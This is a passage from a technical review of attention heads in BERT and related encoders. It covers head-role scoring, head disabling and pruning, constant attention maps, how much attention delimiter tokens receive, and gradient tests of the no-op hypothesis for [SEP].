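Pande and colleagues objected that studies used a different measure for each kind of head, and proposed one score for all of them. For each token $t$ and each role, they define a "sieve" $S(t)$, the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The sieve of a local head contains the token itself and two neighbours on each side. For a syntactic head, a parser picks out the grammatically related tokens. In an input of $n$ tokens, the score is the average weight inside the sieve divided by the average weight over the whole input:

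$$\beta(t) = \frac{\frac{1}{|S(t)|}\sum_{j \in S(t)} \alpha_{tj}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{tj}} = \frac{n}{|S(t)|} \sum_{j \in S(t)} \alpha_{tj}$$

The second form follows because a token's weights sum to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role.

They scored each head on 1,000 inputs from each of four tasks (QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2). A head gets a role if its mean score for that role is significantly above 3 (one-sided test, $p < 0.05$). They chose 3 partly because the mean of all their scores was about 2.8 and 3 is the next whole number. A higher threshold would assign fewer roles, although one sentence in the paper wrongly implies that most heads would pass it. Each role is tested separately, so a head can have several roles or none.

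On average across the four tasks, 73.43% of heads were delimiter heads and only 9.37% had no role. The first layer had few or no delimiter heads, but every other layer had some, and in the last three layers they were often the only heads with a role. Heads with many roles were most common in layers 5 to 9 on three of the tasks, but in the early layers on QQP. When Pande and colleagues split the four roles into finer ones, such as attention to [CLS] and to [SEP], one head on QNLI had eight of them.

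The threshold behind the 73.43% figure is low, so the figure does not by itself show that delimiters dominate the network. To score 3, a head must put a share of $3|S|/n$ of its attention on the sieve. The table gives this share for inputs of different lengths.

| Input | Share needed for a delimiter head | Share needed for a local head |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, 25 tokens, two delimiters | 24% | 60% |
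| Sentence pair, 40 tokens, three delimiters | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Sentence pair, 128 tokens, three delimiters | 7% | 12% |

A head with 25% of its attention on delimiters would usually count as a delimiter head here, but its map might not look vertical to a human annotator. This may be why Pande and colleagues found so many delimiter heads while Kovaleva and colleagues classified 61% of the QQP maps as heterogeneous. The thresholds also depend on input length, so a head can gain or lose a role when the texts change length, even if its attention shares stay the same.

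The block role has a more serious problem, which is that a block head could almost never reach a score of 3 under the published formula. If two sentences are equally long, a token's own sentence makes up about half of the input, so a head that keeps all its attention there scores only about 2. With unequal sentences, the score is higher for tokens in the shorter one and lower for those in the longer one, but the average over tokens is still about 2. Yet Pande and colleagues report many block heads, so their calculation must differ from the formula in some way that the paper doesn't explain. Until someone explains the difference, the block counts deserve less trust than the others.

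With 1,000 inputs, the hypothesis tests do little more than check whether a head's average score is above 3. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2, any average above about 3.1 would pass. Only 1.8% of the p-values, or about 41 of 2,304, fell between 0.05 and 0.95. Pande and colleagues introduced the tests because scores vary widely between inputs, so a few extreme inputs can inflate an average. The tests show that a head's average is reliable, but a minority of inputs could still account for it.

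The roles also depend on the task and on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the average block score in the last four layers and lowered the average delimiter score, mostly because attention to [SEP] fell. The earlier layers changed little. Kovaleva and colleagues likewise found the largest changes in the last two layers on every task except QQP.

### Replacing a head's weights with 1/L

If type predicted importance, removing some types of head should hurt a model more than removing others. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled individual heads in their fine-tuned models by replacing each head's attention weights with the uniform value $1/L$. On every task, disabling some heads lowered the score and disabling others raised it. The best single-head gain ranged from 0.1% on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, to 1.2% on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, even disabling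 a random head raised the score on average.

Disabling all 12 heads of a layer sometimes improved scores too. The largest gain was 3.2 percentage points, from disabling the first layer on RTE. On QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2%. Kovaleva and colleagues took these results as evidence that BERT has more parameters than it needs.

The largest gains are less impressive than they look. RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so a 3.2-point gain is about nine examples. The single-head figures are also the best of 144 attempts per task, and the best of many noisy results usually looks good. Picking the best result can't explain why disabling a random head helped on average on MRPC and RTE, but all the measurements for each task use the same small validation set.

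The intervention itself also complicates the reading, because a disabled head still adds the average of all the transformed vectors to every token. What changes depends on the head's original type:

- A broad head already produces something close to this average, so disabling it changes little.
- A uniform block head loses the distinction between the two sentences.
- A next-token head stops copying the neighbour and adds an average of the whole text instead.
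- A head that attends to a [SEP] with a very short transformed vector used to add almost nothing, and now adds the average to every token.

In the last case, the "disabled" head may contribute more than it did before, and the unwanted average could lower the score even if the head's original output was useless. Kovaleva and colleagues reasonably chose $1/L$ to keep information flowing through the head, but the result measures the effect of imposing an average rather than deleting the head.

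Later work on time series data shows that type does not always predict importance. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) compares replacements for the attention matrix in models that forecast data such as road traffic. On two datasets, uniform weights kept performance stable, while zero weights caused a slight drop.

Kovaleva and colleagues also described two heads in pre-trained BERT more specifically than the class labels allow. In 473 short sentences with annotated semantic roles, such as the buyer and the goods in a sale, these heads tended to link the annotated words. The linked words were at least two tokens apart, so adjacency alone couldn't explain the links. Disabling either head in the fine-tuned models didn't lower accuracy on any of the tasks.

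In contrast, the models fine-tuned on STS-B and RTE relied on the word-matching head in the fourth layer and on a second head that also matches words. Comparing words across sentences is plausibly a good strategy for these tasks. All four heads respond to the words in the input, but only the two word-matching heads mattered, and only for some tasks. For the other tasks, Kovaleva and colleagues found no important heads that were similarly interpretable.

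### Pruning heads

Prasanna and colleagues removed heads completely. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 for an active head and 0 for a removed one, and used a measure of importance that Michel, Levy and Neubig had proposed in 2019:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This is the average size of the change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's error) per small change in the switch. They fine-tuned BERT-base (uncased) on nine GLUE tasks, with five random seeds per task. In each round they removed the least important 10% of heads and the least important feed-forward network, and they continued as long as the model kept at least 90% of its full score. They then tried removing more heads, and finally more feed-forward networks.

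To compare survival with type, they focused on "super-survivors", the heads that survived with all five seeds for a task. The correlation between being a super-survivor and having heterogeneous attention was 0.015. They also labelled 600 more maps so that they could classify maps in which each weight was multiplied by the length of the transformed vector. The correlation was then 0.025. Even the larger value corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variance, so heterogeneous attention is almost useless for predicting whether a head will survive.

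Some types were still more likely to survive than others. In the raw maps, super-survivors had considerably more block and vertical patterns than the 144 heads as a whole. Taking vector lengths into account reduced the attention to special tokens, but on QNLI, MRPC and QQP the super-survivors still had many vertical maps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vertical map always marks an idle head. Many super-survivors also had diagonal maps, which seemed redundant to Prasanna and colleagues.

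Measurement error probably weakens these correlations. The classifier had an F1 of 0.81 on raw maps and 0.74 on the adjusted ones. The five seeds also agreed only weakly on which heads survived, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15 to 0.32 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Most heads had low importance scores at any given point, so small differences in score determined which ones were removed. Still, such errors alone would be unlikely to reduce a strong correlation between heterogeneous maps and survival to 0.02.

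The number of heads a model needs also depends on whether its feed-forward networks are pruned too. About 49% of heads survived when Prasanna and colleagues pruned both together, but only 22% when they pruned heads alone. Fine-tuning again after pruning can also make the choice of parts matter less. On MNLI, where the full model scored 0.84, the surviving parts scored 0.80 after being reset to their pre-trained weights and fine-tuned again. A random selection of the same size scored 0.79, and a selection made up mainly of discarded parts scored 0.80. The choice mattered more on QNLI, where the surviving parts scored 0.89, the random selection 0.84 and the mainly discarded parts 0.77.

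Some evidence suggests a closer link between behaviour and importance in other models. Clark and colleagues point out that when Voita and colleagues (2019) pruned translation models, the heads that remained tended to have identifiable behaviours. The difference may come from training. A translation model learns one task from the start, whereas BERT learns to predict masked words and is then fine-tuned on GLUE tasks that may need few of its heads.

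### Replacing attention with a constant map

Pruning removes everything a head does, and $1/L$ imposes a pattern that the head may never have had. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tried something in between. For each head they averaged its attention maps over a task's training examples and used this average map for every input:

$$y_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

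The constant weight $C_{ij}$ depends only on the positions $i$ and $j$, so the head's attention no longer varies with the words. Tokens still exchange information because the transformed vectors depend on the text. The change has almost no effect on a head that always attends to the next token, but it prevents a head from locating the subject of a verb.

A constant attention map works for a delimiter head only if the delimiters stay in the same positions, but the position of [SEP] normally depends on the length of the text. Hassid and colleagues therefore put the final [SEP] at the end of the input, after any padding, and always put the separator between two sentences in the middle. Fixing the sentence boundary also lets a constant map capture a block pattern.

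They tested base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six tasks. The models stayed frozen, and a small classifier on top learned each task from the vectors of all layers. Replacing every attention map with a constant one lowered scores by 8% on average, compared with the same setup using normal attention. Replacing half of the heads caused little or no loss in almost all cases, and BERT-base improved in some. Models with better original scores tended to lose more when all their attention was constant.

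The results differ greatly between tasks, which the average does not show. The table gives the scores for RoBERTa-base with normal attention and with three replacements. The distance-based map gives the most weight to the current token and less to tokens further away. Setting the weights to zero amounts to removing all heads.

| Task | Normal attention | Average map | Distance-based map | Zero weights |
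|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable?) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| MRPC | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| MNLI | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Recognizing names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Comparing the average map with zero weights shows how much fixed patterns contribute. For recognizing names, removing attention lowers the score by 0.35 points, and the average maps recover 0.32 of them. On MNLI, removing attention lowers the score by 0.12 and the average maps recover only 0.03, so most of the benefit of attention there depends on choosing tokens to suit the input. MRPC is not very informative for this comparison, because even the model without attention scores 0.80.

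Hassid and colleagues also looked at the average attention maps of RoBERTa-base. About 90% had a diagonal pattern, which by their definition includes attention to the token itself, and about 40% put most of their weight on [CLS] or [SEP], sometimes along with a diagonal. The researchers think these patterns partly explain why constant maps work so well. But averaging also favours such patterns, because a head's attention to particular words falls on different positions in different texts and gets spread out in the average.

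To decide which half of the heads to replace, Hassid and colleagues let each head learn a mixture of its normal map and its constant map, then replaced the heads that relied least on the normal one. On MNLI, this worked better than choosing heads at random or by layer, and replacing the heads that relied most on the normal map worked worst. So heads differ in how much they need input-dependent attention, though they didn't break this down by pattern type.

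Masked-word prediction suffered more than the other tasks. Hassid and colleagues argue that this is because the models are specialized in their training task and adapt less well to changes there. As support, they show that performance dropped less for ELECTRA, a related model trained to detect replaced tokens instead of predicting masked ones. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting masked words, so its performance had less room to drop. Predicting masked words may still need input-dependent attention more than the other tasks do.

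### Constant attention in text-generating models

Two studies from September 2026 used averaged attention in models that generate text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged the attention between pairs of vocabulary entries, such as from "was" to "October", whereas Hassid and colleagues had averaged over positions. They replaced every head with these averages in three sizes of the Pythia model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at different points in training. Early in training, the replacement left the loss unchanged. A difference in loss appeared around the time the models learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, and then grew. One would expect a fixed average to fail at this point, because it doesn't depend on which words came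 earlier in a particular text.

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tried to make training more efficient. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the same layout as BERT-base. Halfway through training, they measured how much each head's attention map varied between inputs, then substituted fixed averages for the maps of the 25% of heads that varied least. The rest of the model continued to learn. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 0.77% higher than with normal attention, and 2.5% higher when they replaced half of the heads.

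The replaced heads had simple patterns. Li and colleagues describe each fixed map with two lists of numbers:

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp(a_j + r_{i-j}) \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

The term $a_j$ raises or lowers the attention to position $j$ for every attending token, which gives a vertical pattern. The term $r_{i-j}$ depends only on distance and gives a diagonal pattern. Together, the terms can describe mixtures of these patterns, as well as broad attention. Li and colleagues did not replace heads that this formula fitted poorly. For the heads they replaced, using the formula instead of the full average map changed final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

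The selection favours broad heads partly because small weights can only vary by small amounts. The selected heads spread their attention more widely than other heads in the same layers, and put 19% of it on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others. At 25%, replacing randomly chosen heads instead of the selected ones, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the increase in perplexity.

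Replacing heads also does less damage when the model has time to adapt. Replacing a quarter of the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%, but replacing them after training raised it by 8.2%. But the damage to a finished model can be small on some tasks. In Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, replacing 10% of heads with no further training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 percentage points across five tasks.

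Li and colleagues also compared fixing a head's attention with removing the head. In the small model, with the same amount of training text, fixing the attention maps of half the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing those heads raised it by 3.0%. The heads were therefore still useful, even though their attention varied little. But they were not the best ones to remove, because removing heads chosen by a gradient-based importance score, similar to that of Prasanna and colleagues, gave lower perplexity in the small model than fixing the low-variance heads. In a model with 1 billion parameters, fixing the low-variance heads worked slightly better, but that comparison rests on a single pre-training run.

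## How much attention [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation receive

Every taxonomy has a category for heads that attend to delimiters, but the categories don't specify how much attention delimiters receive. Clark and colleagues measured this for pre-trained BERT-base, and later studies repeated parts of the measurement on fine-tuned models, tables and program code. The figures are hard to compare because the studies count repeated tokens differently.

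### Pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia text

Clark and colleagues used 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. They formatted the segments as in pre-training but masked no words. For each head, they averaged the attention to [CLS], to [SEP], and to periods and commas.

BERT's attention heads favour [CLS] in the early layers, [SEP] in the middle layers, and periods and commas in the deep layers. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5 and makes up over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. [SEP] appears twice per input and would receive only 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly, so its actual share in these layers is more than 32 times that. Attention to [SEP] in these five layers alone accounts for more than a fifth of the whole network's attention.

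Punctuation cannot exceed its baseline by as much because there is more of it. In the Wikipedia sequences of Kobayashi and colleagues, periods and commas made up 8.4% of tokens, or about ten per sequence. A head that gave them all its attention would reach only about 12 times the baseline. A head in a deep layer with half its attention on punctuation would give each mark about 5% on average, so its attention map would usually have several faint stripes instead of one or two dark ones.

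Shares this large also affect how we read the rest of an attention map. Rogers and colleagues note that many studies leave out the special tokens and analyse attention between words. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of a noun's attention to [SEP] and 0.06 to a verb. Without [SEP], the verb has 60% of what remains, and the head appears to attend mainly to verbs. Clark and colleagues also ignored [SEP] and [CLS] when they scored heads on grammar, but they report that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

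Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, report similar results for the first and last layers of a 12-layer BERT with 128-token inputs. Attention in the first layers is dispersed, with [CLS] as the most common target, and in the last layers it falls on periods and commas. But in the middle of the network, at layer 6 (layer 7 counting from 1), they see attention concentrated along the diagonal, whereas Clark and colleagues found over half of it on [SEP]. Halevi and colleagues' printed example has only one [SEP], which may contribute to the difference. Because they describe attention maps without giving shares by token type, this is weak evidence against the earlier measurement.

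### Why these tokens

Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT treats [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas differently from other tokens because it can rely on them being present. [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input, and the training code never masks them. Periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". The uncased model, which Google trained separately, shows a similar pattern, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run.

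This explanation is plausible for [CLS] and [SEP] but less so for punctuation. If frequency were enough, "the" should also receive heavy attention, but Clark and colleagues do not list it among the tokens that do. The explanation also doesn't show why attention changes with depth, since [CLS] and [SEP] are equally available to every layer.

Next-sentence prediction is probably not necessary for strong attention to delimiters, since the pattern also appears in RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT that drops this objective. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021) compares how attention weights are distributed for different tokens. [SEP] and [CLS] are outliers in pre-trained BERT, and the start-of-text token and the period are outliers in one RoBERTa head. Hassid and colleagues found that about 40% of RoBERTa-base's average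 attention maps put most of their weight on its equivalents of [CLS] and [SEP]. Next-sentence prediction may still affect which delimiter receives the most attention in a given head.

### Fine-tuned BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues suspected that vertical stripes might mark words that matter for a task, such as "not" when a model judges whether one text follows from another. They tested this on BERT-base (uncased), fine-tuned separately on seven GLUE tasks. For each head and each type of token, they computed

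$$s = \max_{j \in T} \; \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_{ij}$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens of that type in the input and $L$ is the input's length. The score is thus the average weight on the most attended token of the type. They then averaged the scores over all examples that contained the type.

The stripes fell almost entirely on [CLS] and [SEP]. On every task, the earlier layers attended more to [CLS] and the later ones to [SEP], as in the pre-trained model. Nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words did not produce comparable stripes. Fine-tuning increased some heads' attention to nouns and direct objects on MRPC, RTE and QQP, and to negation words on QNLI, but these weights remained negligible next to those of [CLS] and [SEP]. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the stripes generally come from pre-training, not from task-specific reasoning.

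The formula takes the maximum over tokens of the same type, so it can understate the total attention that common word types receive. If an input has ten nouns and each receives an average weight of 0.03, nouns get 30% of the attention but score only 0.03. The result shows that no single noun receives nearly as much attention as [SEP], but nouns as a group may still receive a lot.

The maximum also affects the comparison between tasks. Scores for [SEP] were higher on SST-2 than on the other tasks, which Kovaleva and colleagues attribute to its single-sentence inputs, which have one [SEP] instead of two. A head that always gives 60% of its attention to [SEP] would score 0.60 on SST-2, but only 0.30 on a sentence pair if it split that attention equally between the two [SEP] tokens. SST-2 inputs are also short, so each token would get a larger share if attention were spread evenly. The higher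 score is therefore not evidence that sentiment analysis makes BERT rely more on [SEP].

### The last layers and the final [CLS]

A fine-tuned BERT classifies a text from the final vector of [CLS], so the last layer is the final point where [CLS] can collect information from other tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues found that in this layer [CLS] attends most to [SEP] on MRPC, SST-2, QQP and MNLI. On STS-B, RTE and QNLI, they inspected the attention maps by hand and found the largest weights on punctuation, which they consider similar to [SEP].

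This is compatible with the broad last-layer attention from [CLS] that Clark and colleagues measured in the pre-trained model, since broad attention can still give one token clearly more weight than any other. Fine-tuning may also have narrowed the attention.

Fine-tuning changed the last two layers most on every task except QQP. Kovaleva and colleagues measured the change by turning each attention map into a list of weights and computing the cosine similarity between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models' lists.

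Large weights dominate this measure. Consider a head in which every token gives 0.8 to [SEP] and 0.2 to one particular word. If fine-tuning moves the entire 0.2 to a different word, the cosine similarity is still $0.64/0.68 \approx 0.94$. A head could attend to completely different words after fine-tuning and appear almost unchanged. A large drop in similarity for such a head would mean that its attention to [SEP] had changed too, but wouldn't show whether it had risen or fallen. Pande and colleagues found that attention to [SEP] fell in the last four layers of their own four fine-tuned models.

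Kovaleva and colleagues go further and attribute the benefit of fine-tuning to these two layers. Fine-tuned models scored 35.9 points higher on average than pre-trained BERT. But pre-trained BERT got 49.1% on SST-2, which has two classes, and 31.7% on MNLI, which has three. Guessing would do about as well, so the output layer was presumably untrained. Much of the gain could come from training the output layer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the changed attention contributed.

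### Inputs with many separators

The number of [SEP] tokens matters even more when an input has many of them. Take a head in which every [SEP] scores 5 higher than all other tokens, which score equally. With $m$ [SEP] tokens among $n$ tokens, their total share is

$$\frac{m e^5}{m e^5 + (n - m)}$$

The table gives the result for a few inputs. The head's scores are the same in every row.

| Input length | [SEP] tokens | Attention to all [SEP] tokens | Attention to each one |
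|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 128 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 512 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Ten separators receive more attention in total than two, but the attention per separator is only about a quarter as large. A study would therefore find an increase in delimiter attention if it reported the total, but a steep fall if it reported the maximum or average per token.

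The table-search model of Chen and colleagues is close to this situation because its inputs contain many separators in at most 128 tokens. The [SEP] vectors are nearly identical in the higher layers, so each [SEP] must receive about the same attention there. Chen and colleagues do not report attention shares, so it is unknown whether the [SEP] tokens together receive more attention than they do in ordinary sentence pairs.

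They also found that the vectors of [CLS] and [SEP] are very similar from layer 2 to layer 8 of this 24-layer model, and suggest that [CLS] may be collecting information about the segments in those layers. Because the vectors are so similar, an attention head in these layers needs to pick up on small differences to favour one token over the other.

### BERT trained on program code

The clearest exception to heavy delimiter attention is the BERT-base (cased) model that Sharma and Fard (2022) trained from scratch on Java code in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*. They used about 165,000 code samples with the comments removed, and treated lines of code as sentences. Average attention to [CLS] and [SEP] ranged from 0 to 0.10 across heads and layers, compared with a range of 0 to 0.6 for English, which they read from the results of Clark and colleagues. [SEP] received more attention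 than [CLS] in every layer, including the early ones, where English BERT gives more attention to [CLS].

Part of the gap arises because Sharma and Fard divide the attention to each special token by its number of occurrences, whereas the English figures for [SEP] cover both occurrences together. With two [SEP] tokens per input, the English maximum of 0.6 would become 0.3, which is still three times the Java maximum. Longer inputs could account for some of the remainder. In the table above, the figure for the same head falls almost fourfold, from a total of 0.70 on 128 tokens to 0.18 per [SEP] on 512 tokens.

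These adjustments probably don't explain the whole difference. The figure for [CLS] is also low, and dividing by occurrences doesn't change it because [CLS] occurs only once per input. The Java model also had far less training data than Google's BERT, and its heads may have specialized less. Its 94.75% accuracy on next-sentence prediction, which Sharma and Fard regard as a sign of proper training, doesn't guarantee similar attention patterns. Measuring the total for [SEP] on 128-token Java inputs would show how much of the difference is real.

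A low percentage of attention can still be well above an even share. In a 128-token input, a head that puts 10% of its attention on [CLS] gives it about 13 times what it would get if attention were spread evenly.

According to Sharma and Fard, the attention in their model goes mostly to identifiers, such as variable and class names, which get 30–45% in all but the last layer. This must be the combined share for all identifiers in an input, not an average per occurrence like the figure for [SEP], because at 30% each an input could contain at most three identifiers, and most Java functions have many more. The fair comparison is therefore with the proportion of tokens that are identifiers, which Sharma and Fard do not give. They do note that identifiers and separators such as ";" and "{" are the most frequent tokens in code, so heads that spread their attention evenly might produce much of the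 same result.

In other respects, the Java model resembles English BERT. Attention to [SEP] rises between layers 4 and 6, but then declines until layer 10 instead of staying high. In the last layer, code separators receive the most attention, much as periods and commas do in the deep layers of English BERT. Brackets and semicolons, which occur in almost every line of code, may give the model many alternatives to [SEP].

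Because [CLS] receives little attention, Sharma and Fard infer that it summarizes the code poorly. They tested this on clone detection, which means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Replacing the [CLS] vector with a weighted sum of identifier vectors raised F1 by 605% to 0.85 in the first layer, and by 4% to 0.88 with the model's pooled output. In CodeBERT, an existing model for code, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.76.

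The improvement is useful, but the low attention to [CLS] doesn't explain it. Attention to [CLS] (a column of the attention map) determines how much other tokens take from it, while the information [CLS] gathers depends on the attention from [CLS] (a row). A more obvious cause of the large gain in the first layer is that [CLS] has had only one layer to gather information, while identifier vectors carry content from the start.

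### Newer encoders

No one seems to have published a breakdown of attention by token type and layer, like that of Clark and colleagues, for recent BERT-style models such as ModernBERT. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) still relies on the early studies to describe BERT-type models. It reports heavy attention to [SEP] and [CLS] in the deeper layers but omits the shift across layers from [CLS] to [SEP] to punctuation.

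*JTCSE* (2025), a paper on models that turn a sentence into a single vector, reports that the deeper layers of BERT-like models focus on [SEP] or the final punctuation mark at the expense of [CLS]. This agrees with the order found in 2019 and is a problem for systems that use the [CLS] vector to represent the sentence. But the paper's measure compares the length of the [CLS] vector with the combined length of the other tokens' vectors, so it does not give attention shares.

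The closest figure for ModernBERT comes from *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026). They studied Laya, a model based on ModernBERT-large that chooses between answer options, each marked by a [MASK] token in front of it. In their fine-tuned version, the closing [SEP] received 5.8% of the attention from these markers, averaged over all heads and layers. Inputs averaged 101 tokens, so this is about six times what [SEP] would receive if attention were spread evenly.

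The figure is far below the shares found in the middle layers of BERT, but the measurements differ too much for a direct comparison. Khan and colleagues measured attention only from the markers, and 29% of it went to the same marker or other markers. The inputs also contained [CLS] and other [SEP] tokens. The listed shares already add up to about 100%, so attention to these tokens must be counted under other headings, perhaps under the question, which received 24.9%.

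ModernBERT's design would complicate a full measurement as well. Only every third layer lets all tokens attend to each other. In the other layers, a token can attend to at most 64 tokens on either side, so many tokens in a long text cannot attend to a delimiter. Average attention to [SEP] across all layers could then be low even if heads attend to it heavily whenever it is in range.

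## The no-op hypothesis and the gradient evidence

In the middle layers of BERT-base, more than half of all attention goes to [SEP], a token that only marks a boundary. Clark and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that [SEP] collects information about its segment, which other tokens get by attending to it. The second is that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply to a token. They doubted the first explanation because of what [SEP] itself attends to. They called the second use of [SEP] a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing, and tested this explanation with gradients.

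### The aggregation alternative

To aggregate information, [SEP] would have to attend broadly over its segment so that its vector summarized the text. Tokens in later layers would then attend to [SEP] to obtain the summary. This is plausible because BERT already uses [CLS] in a similar way, predicting from its vector alone whether two texts belong together.

Clark and colleagues found little sign that [SEP] collects information from other tokens. More than 90% of the attention from each [SEP] goes to itself and the other [SEP]. In a 128-token input, each of the remaining tokens therefore receives less than 0.08% on average, about a tenth of an even share.

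This is a good reason to doubt aggregation, but it doesn't rule it out. Clark and colleagues don't say whether the 90% figure holds in every layer. If [SEP] attended more broadly in layers 1 to 4, it could collect a summary there and carry it through the residual connection to layer 5, where attention to [SEP] becomes high.

The 90% figure also describes attention weights, which can be a poor measure of how much each attended token contributes to the update. If the transformed vectors of the [SEP] tokens have length 0.1 and those of the words have length 1, the 90% of attention on [SEP] tokens contributes at most 0.09 to the update, while the 10% on words can contribute up to 0.10. Under the no-op hypothesis, attention to [SEP] adds very little, so anyone who accepts it should be careful about using the 90% figure as evidence against aggregation.

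Evidence about [CLS] is similarly ambiguous. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) traces the content of the [CLS] vector back to the input tokens in next-sentence prediction. Most of that content comes from the area around the first [SEP], with the two largest contributions from the tokens directly before and after it. Their content could reach [CLS] through [SEP], or it could reach [CLS] directly, with [SEP] used only to locate the boundary. This method can't distinguish between the two routes.

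Some later descriptions combine the aggregation and no-op explanations. *Attention Sink in Transformers* calls [CLS] and [SEP] "global semantic aggregators" but explains the heavy attention to them with the no-op theory. The two explanations could be true of different heads or layers, but a head can't get both a summary and almost nothing from [SEP] at the same time.

### Head 8-10 and the no-op proposal

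The idea of a no-op came from heads with an identifiable function. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to special tokens is a no-op for when a head's function doesn't apply. In "she read the book", "book" would attend to "read", but "the" would mostly attend to [SEP] because it isn't a direct object.

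A simple arrangement of scores would produce this behaviour. Suppose an input has 30 tokens and one [SEP], which scores 6 for every attending token. The verb scores 9 when its direct object attends and 0 otherwise, and all other tokens score 0. The attention weights are then:

| Attending token | Weight on the verb | Weight on [SEP] |
|---|---|---|
| The direct object | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Any other token | 0.002 | 0.93 |

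The score of [SEP] acts as a threshold. A word has to score well above 6 to receive most of the attention, and if none does, the attention goes to [SEP]. The head therefore doesn't need a separate mechanism to detect that its function is irrelevant.

The evidence from head 8-10 consists of example maps, and Clark and colleagues don't give average weights on [SEP] for different kinds of words. The most informative comparison would be between direct objects and other nouns, such as subjects. If the head does nothing when its function doesn't apply, subjects should attend to [SEP] about as much as adverbs do. If they attend to verbs too, the head's function is broader than its label.

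The head's 86.8% accuracy can't settle this, because it covers only direct objects. Leaving out the special tokens made little difference to the accuracy of most heads, so objects probably attend more to their verbs than to [SEP] in this head.

Conditional behaviour should also make attention to [SEP] vary between tokens. Bai, Sun and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning*, measured this variation for the most attended tokens in BERT and RoBERTa. Their measure is 0 if all tokens give equal attention and close to 1 if a single token gives all of it. Except in the first two layers, the variation was mostly small, so nearly all tokens gave the most attended tokens similar amounts of attention. The no-op hypothesis predicts this if a head's function rarely applies. For example, if 95 tokens in a 100-token input give [SEP] 0.93 of their attention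 and five give it 0.05, the measure is only about 0.02. Heads that attend to [SEP] regardless of the input would also score low, so the measure can't distinguish rarely active heads from permanently idle ones.

### The gradient test

If attention to [SEP] is a no-op, changing it should have little effect on BERT's predictions. To test this, Clark and colleagues computed the derivative of the masked-word loss with respect to each attention weight and took its magnitude:

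$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\right|$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly BERT predicts the hidden words. A derivative of 2 means raising an attention weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.02. Taking the magnitude of each derivative before averaging keeps positive and negative values from cancelling out.

Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5, and from that layer onwards the gradients for this attention are very small. Clark and colleagues concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs, which supports the no-op hypothesis.

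The formula for a head's output shows what this derivative measures. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $y_i$ for token $i$. It points in the direction in which a change to $y_i$ would raise the loss fastest. Since $y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

The derivative is therefore small if the transformed vector $f(x_j)$ is short, if it is nearly perpendicular to $g_i$, or if $g_i$ is small. A small $g_i$ would mean that the loss hardly depends on the head's output for token $i$. The same $g_i$ applies to every token that $i$ attends to, so it can't alone explain why the derivative is smaller for [SEP] than for other tokens. The low values for [SEP] must come mainly from the transformed vectors, which are either short or point in directions that matter little for predicting hidden words.

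If $f(x_{\text{SEP}})$ is short, the head adds almost nothing. If it is long but perpendicular to $g_i$, the head makes a large change to the token, but the change does not affect the masked-word loss. Kobayashi and colleagues later measured these lengths directly.

### Weights must sum to 1

The derivative describes what would happen if one weight changed and all the others stayed the same. A softmax can't do this. If a token gives less attention to [SEP], it must give more to something else. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of attention from [SEP] to token $k$ changes the loss by about

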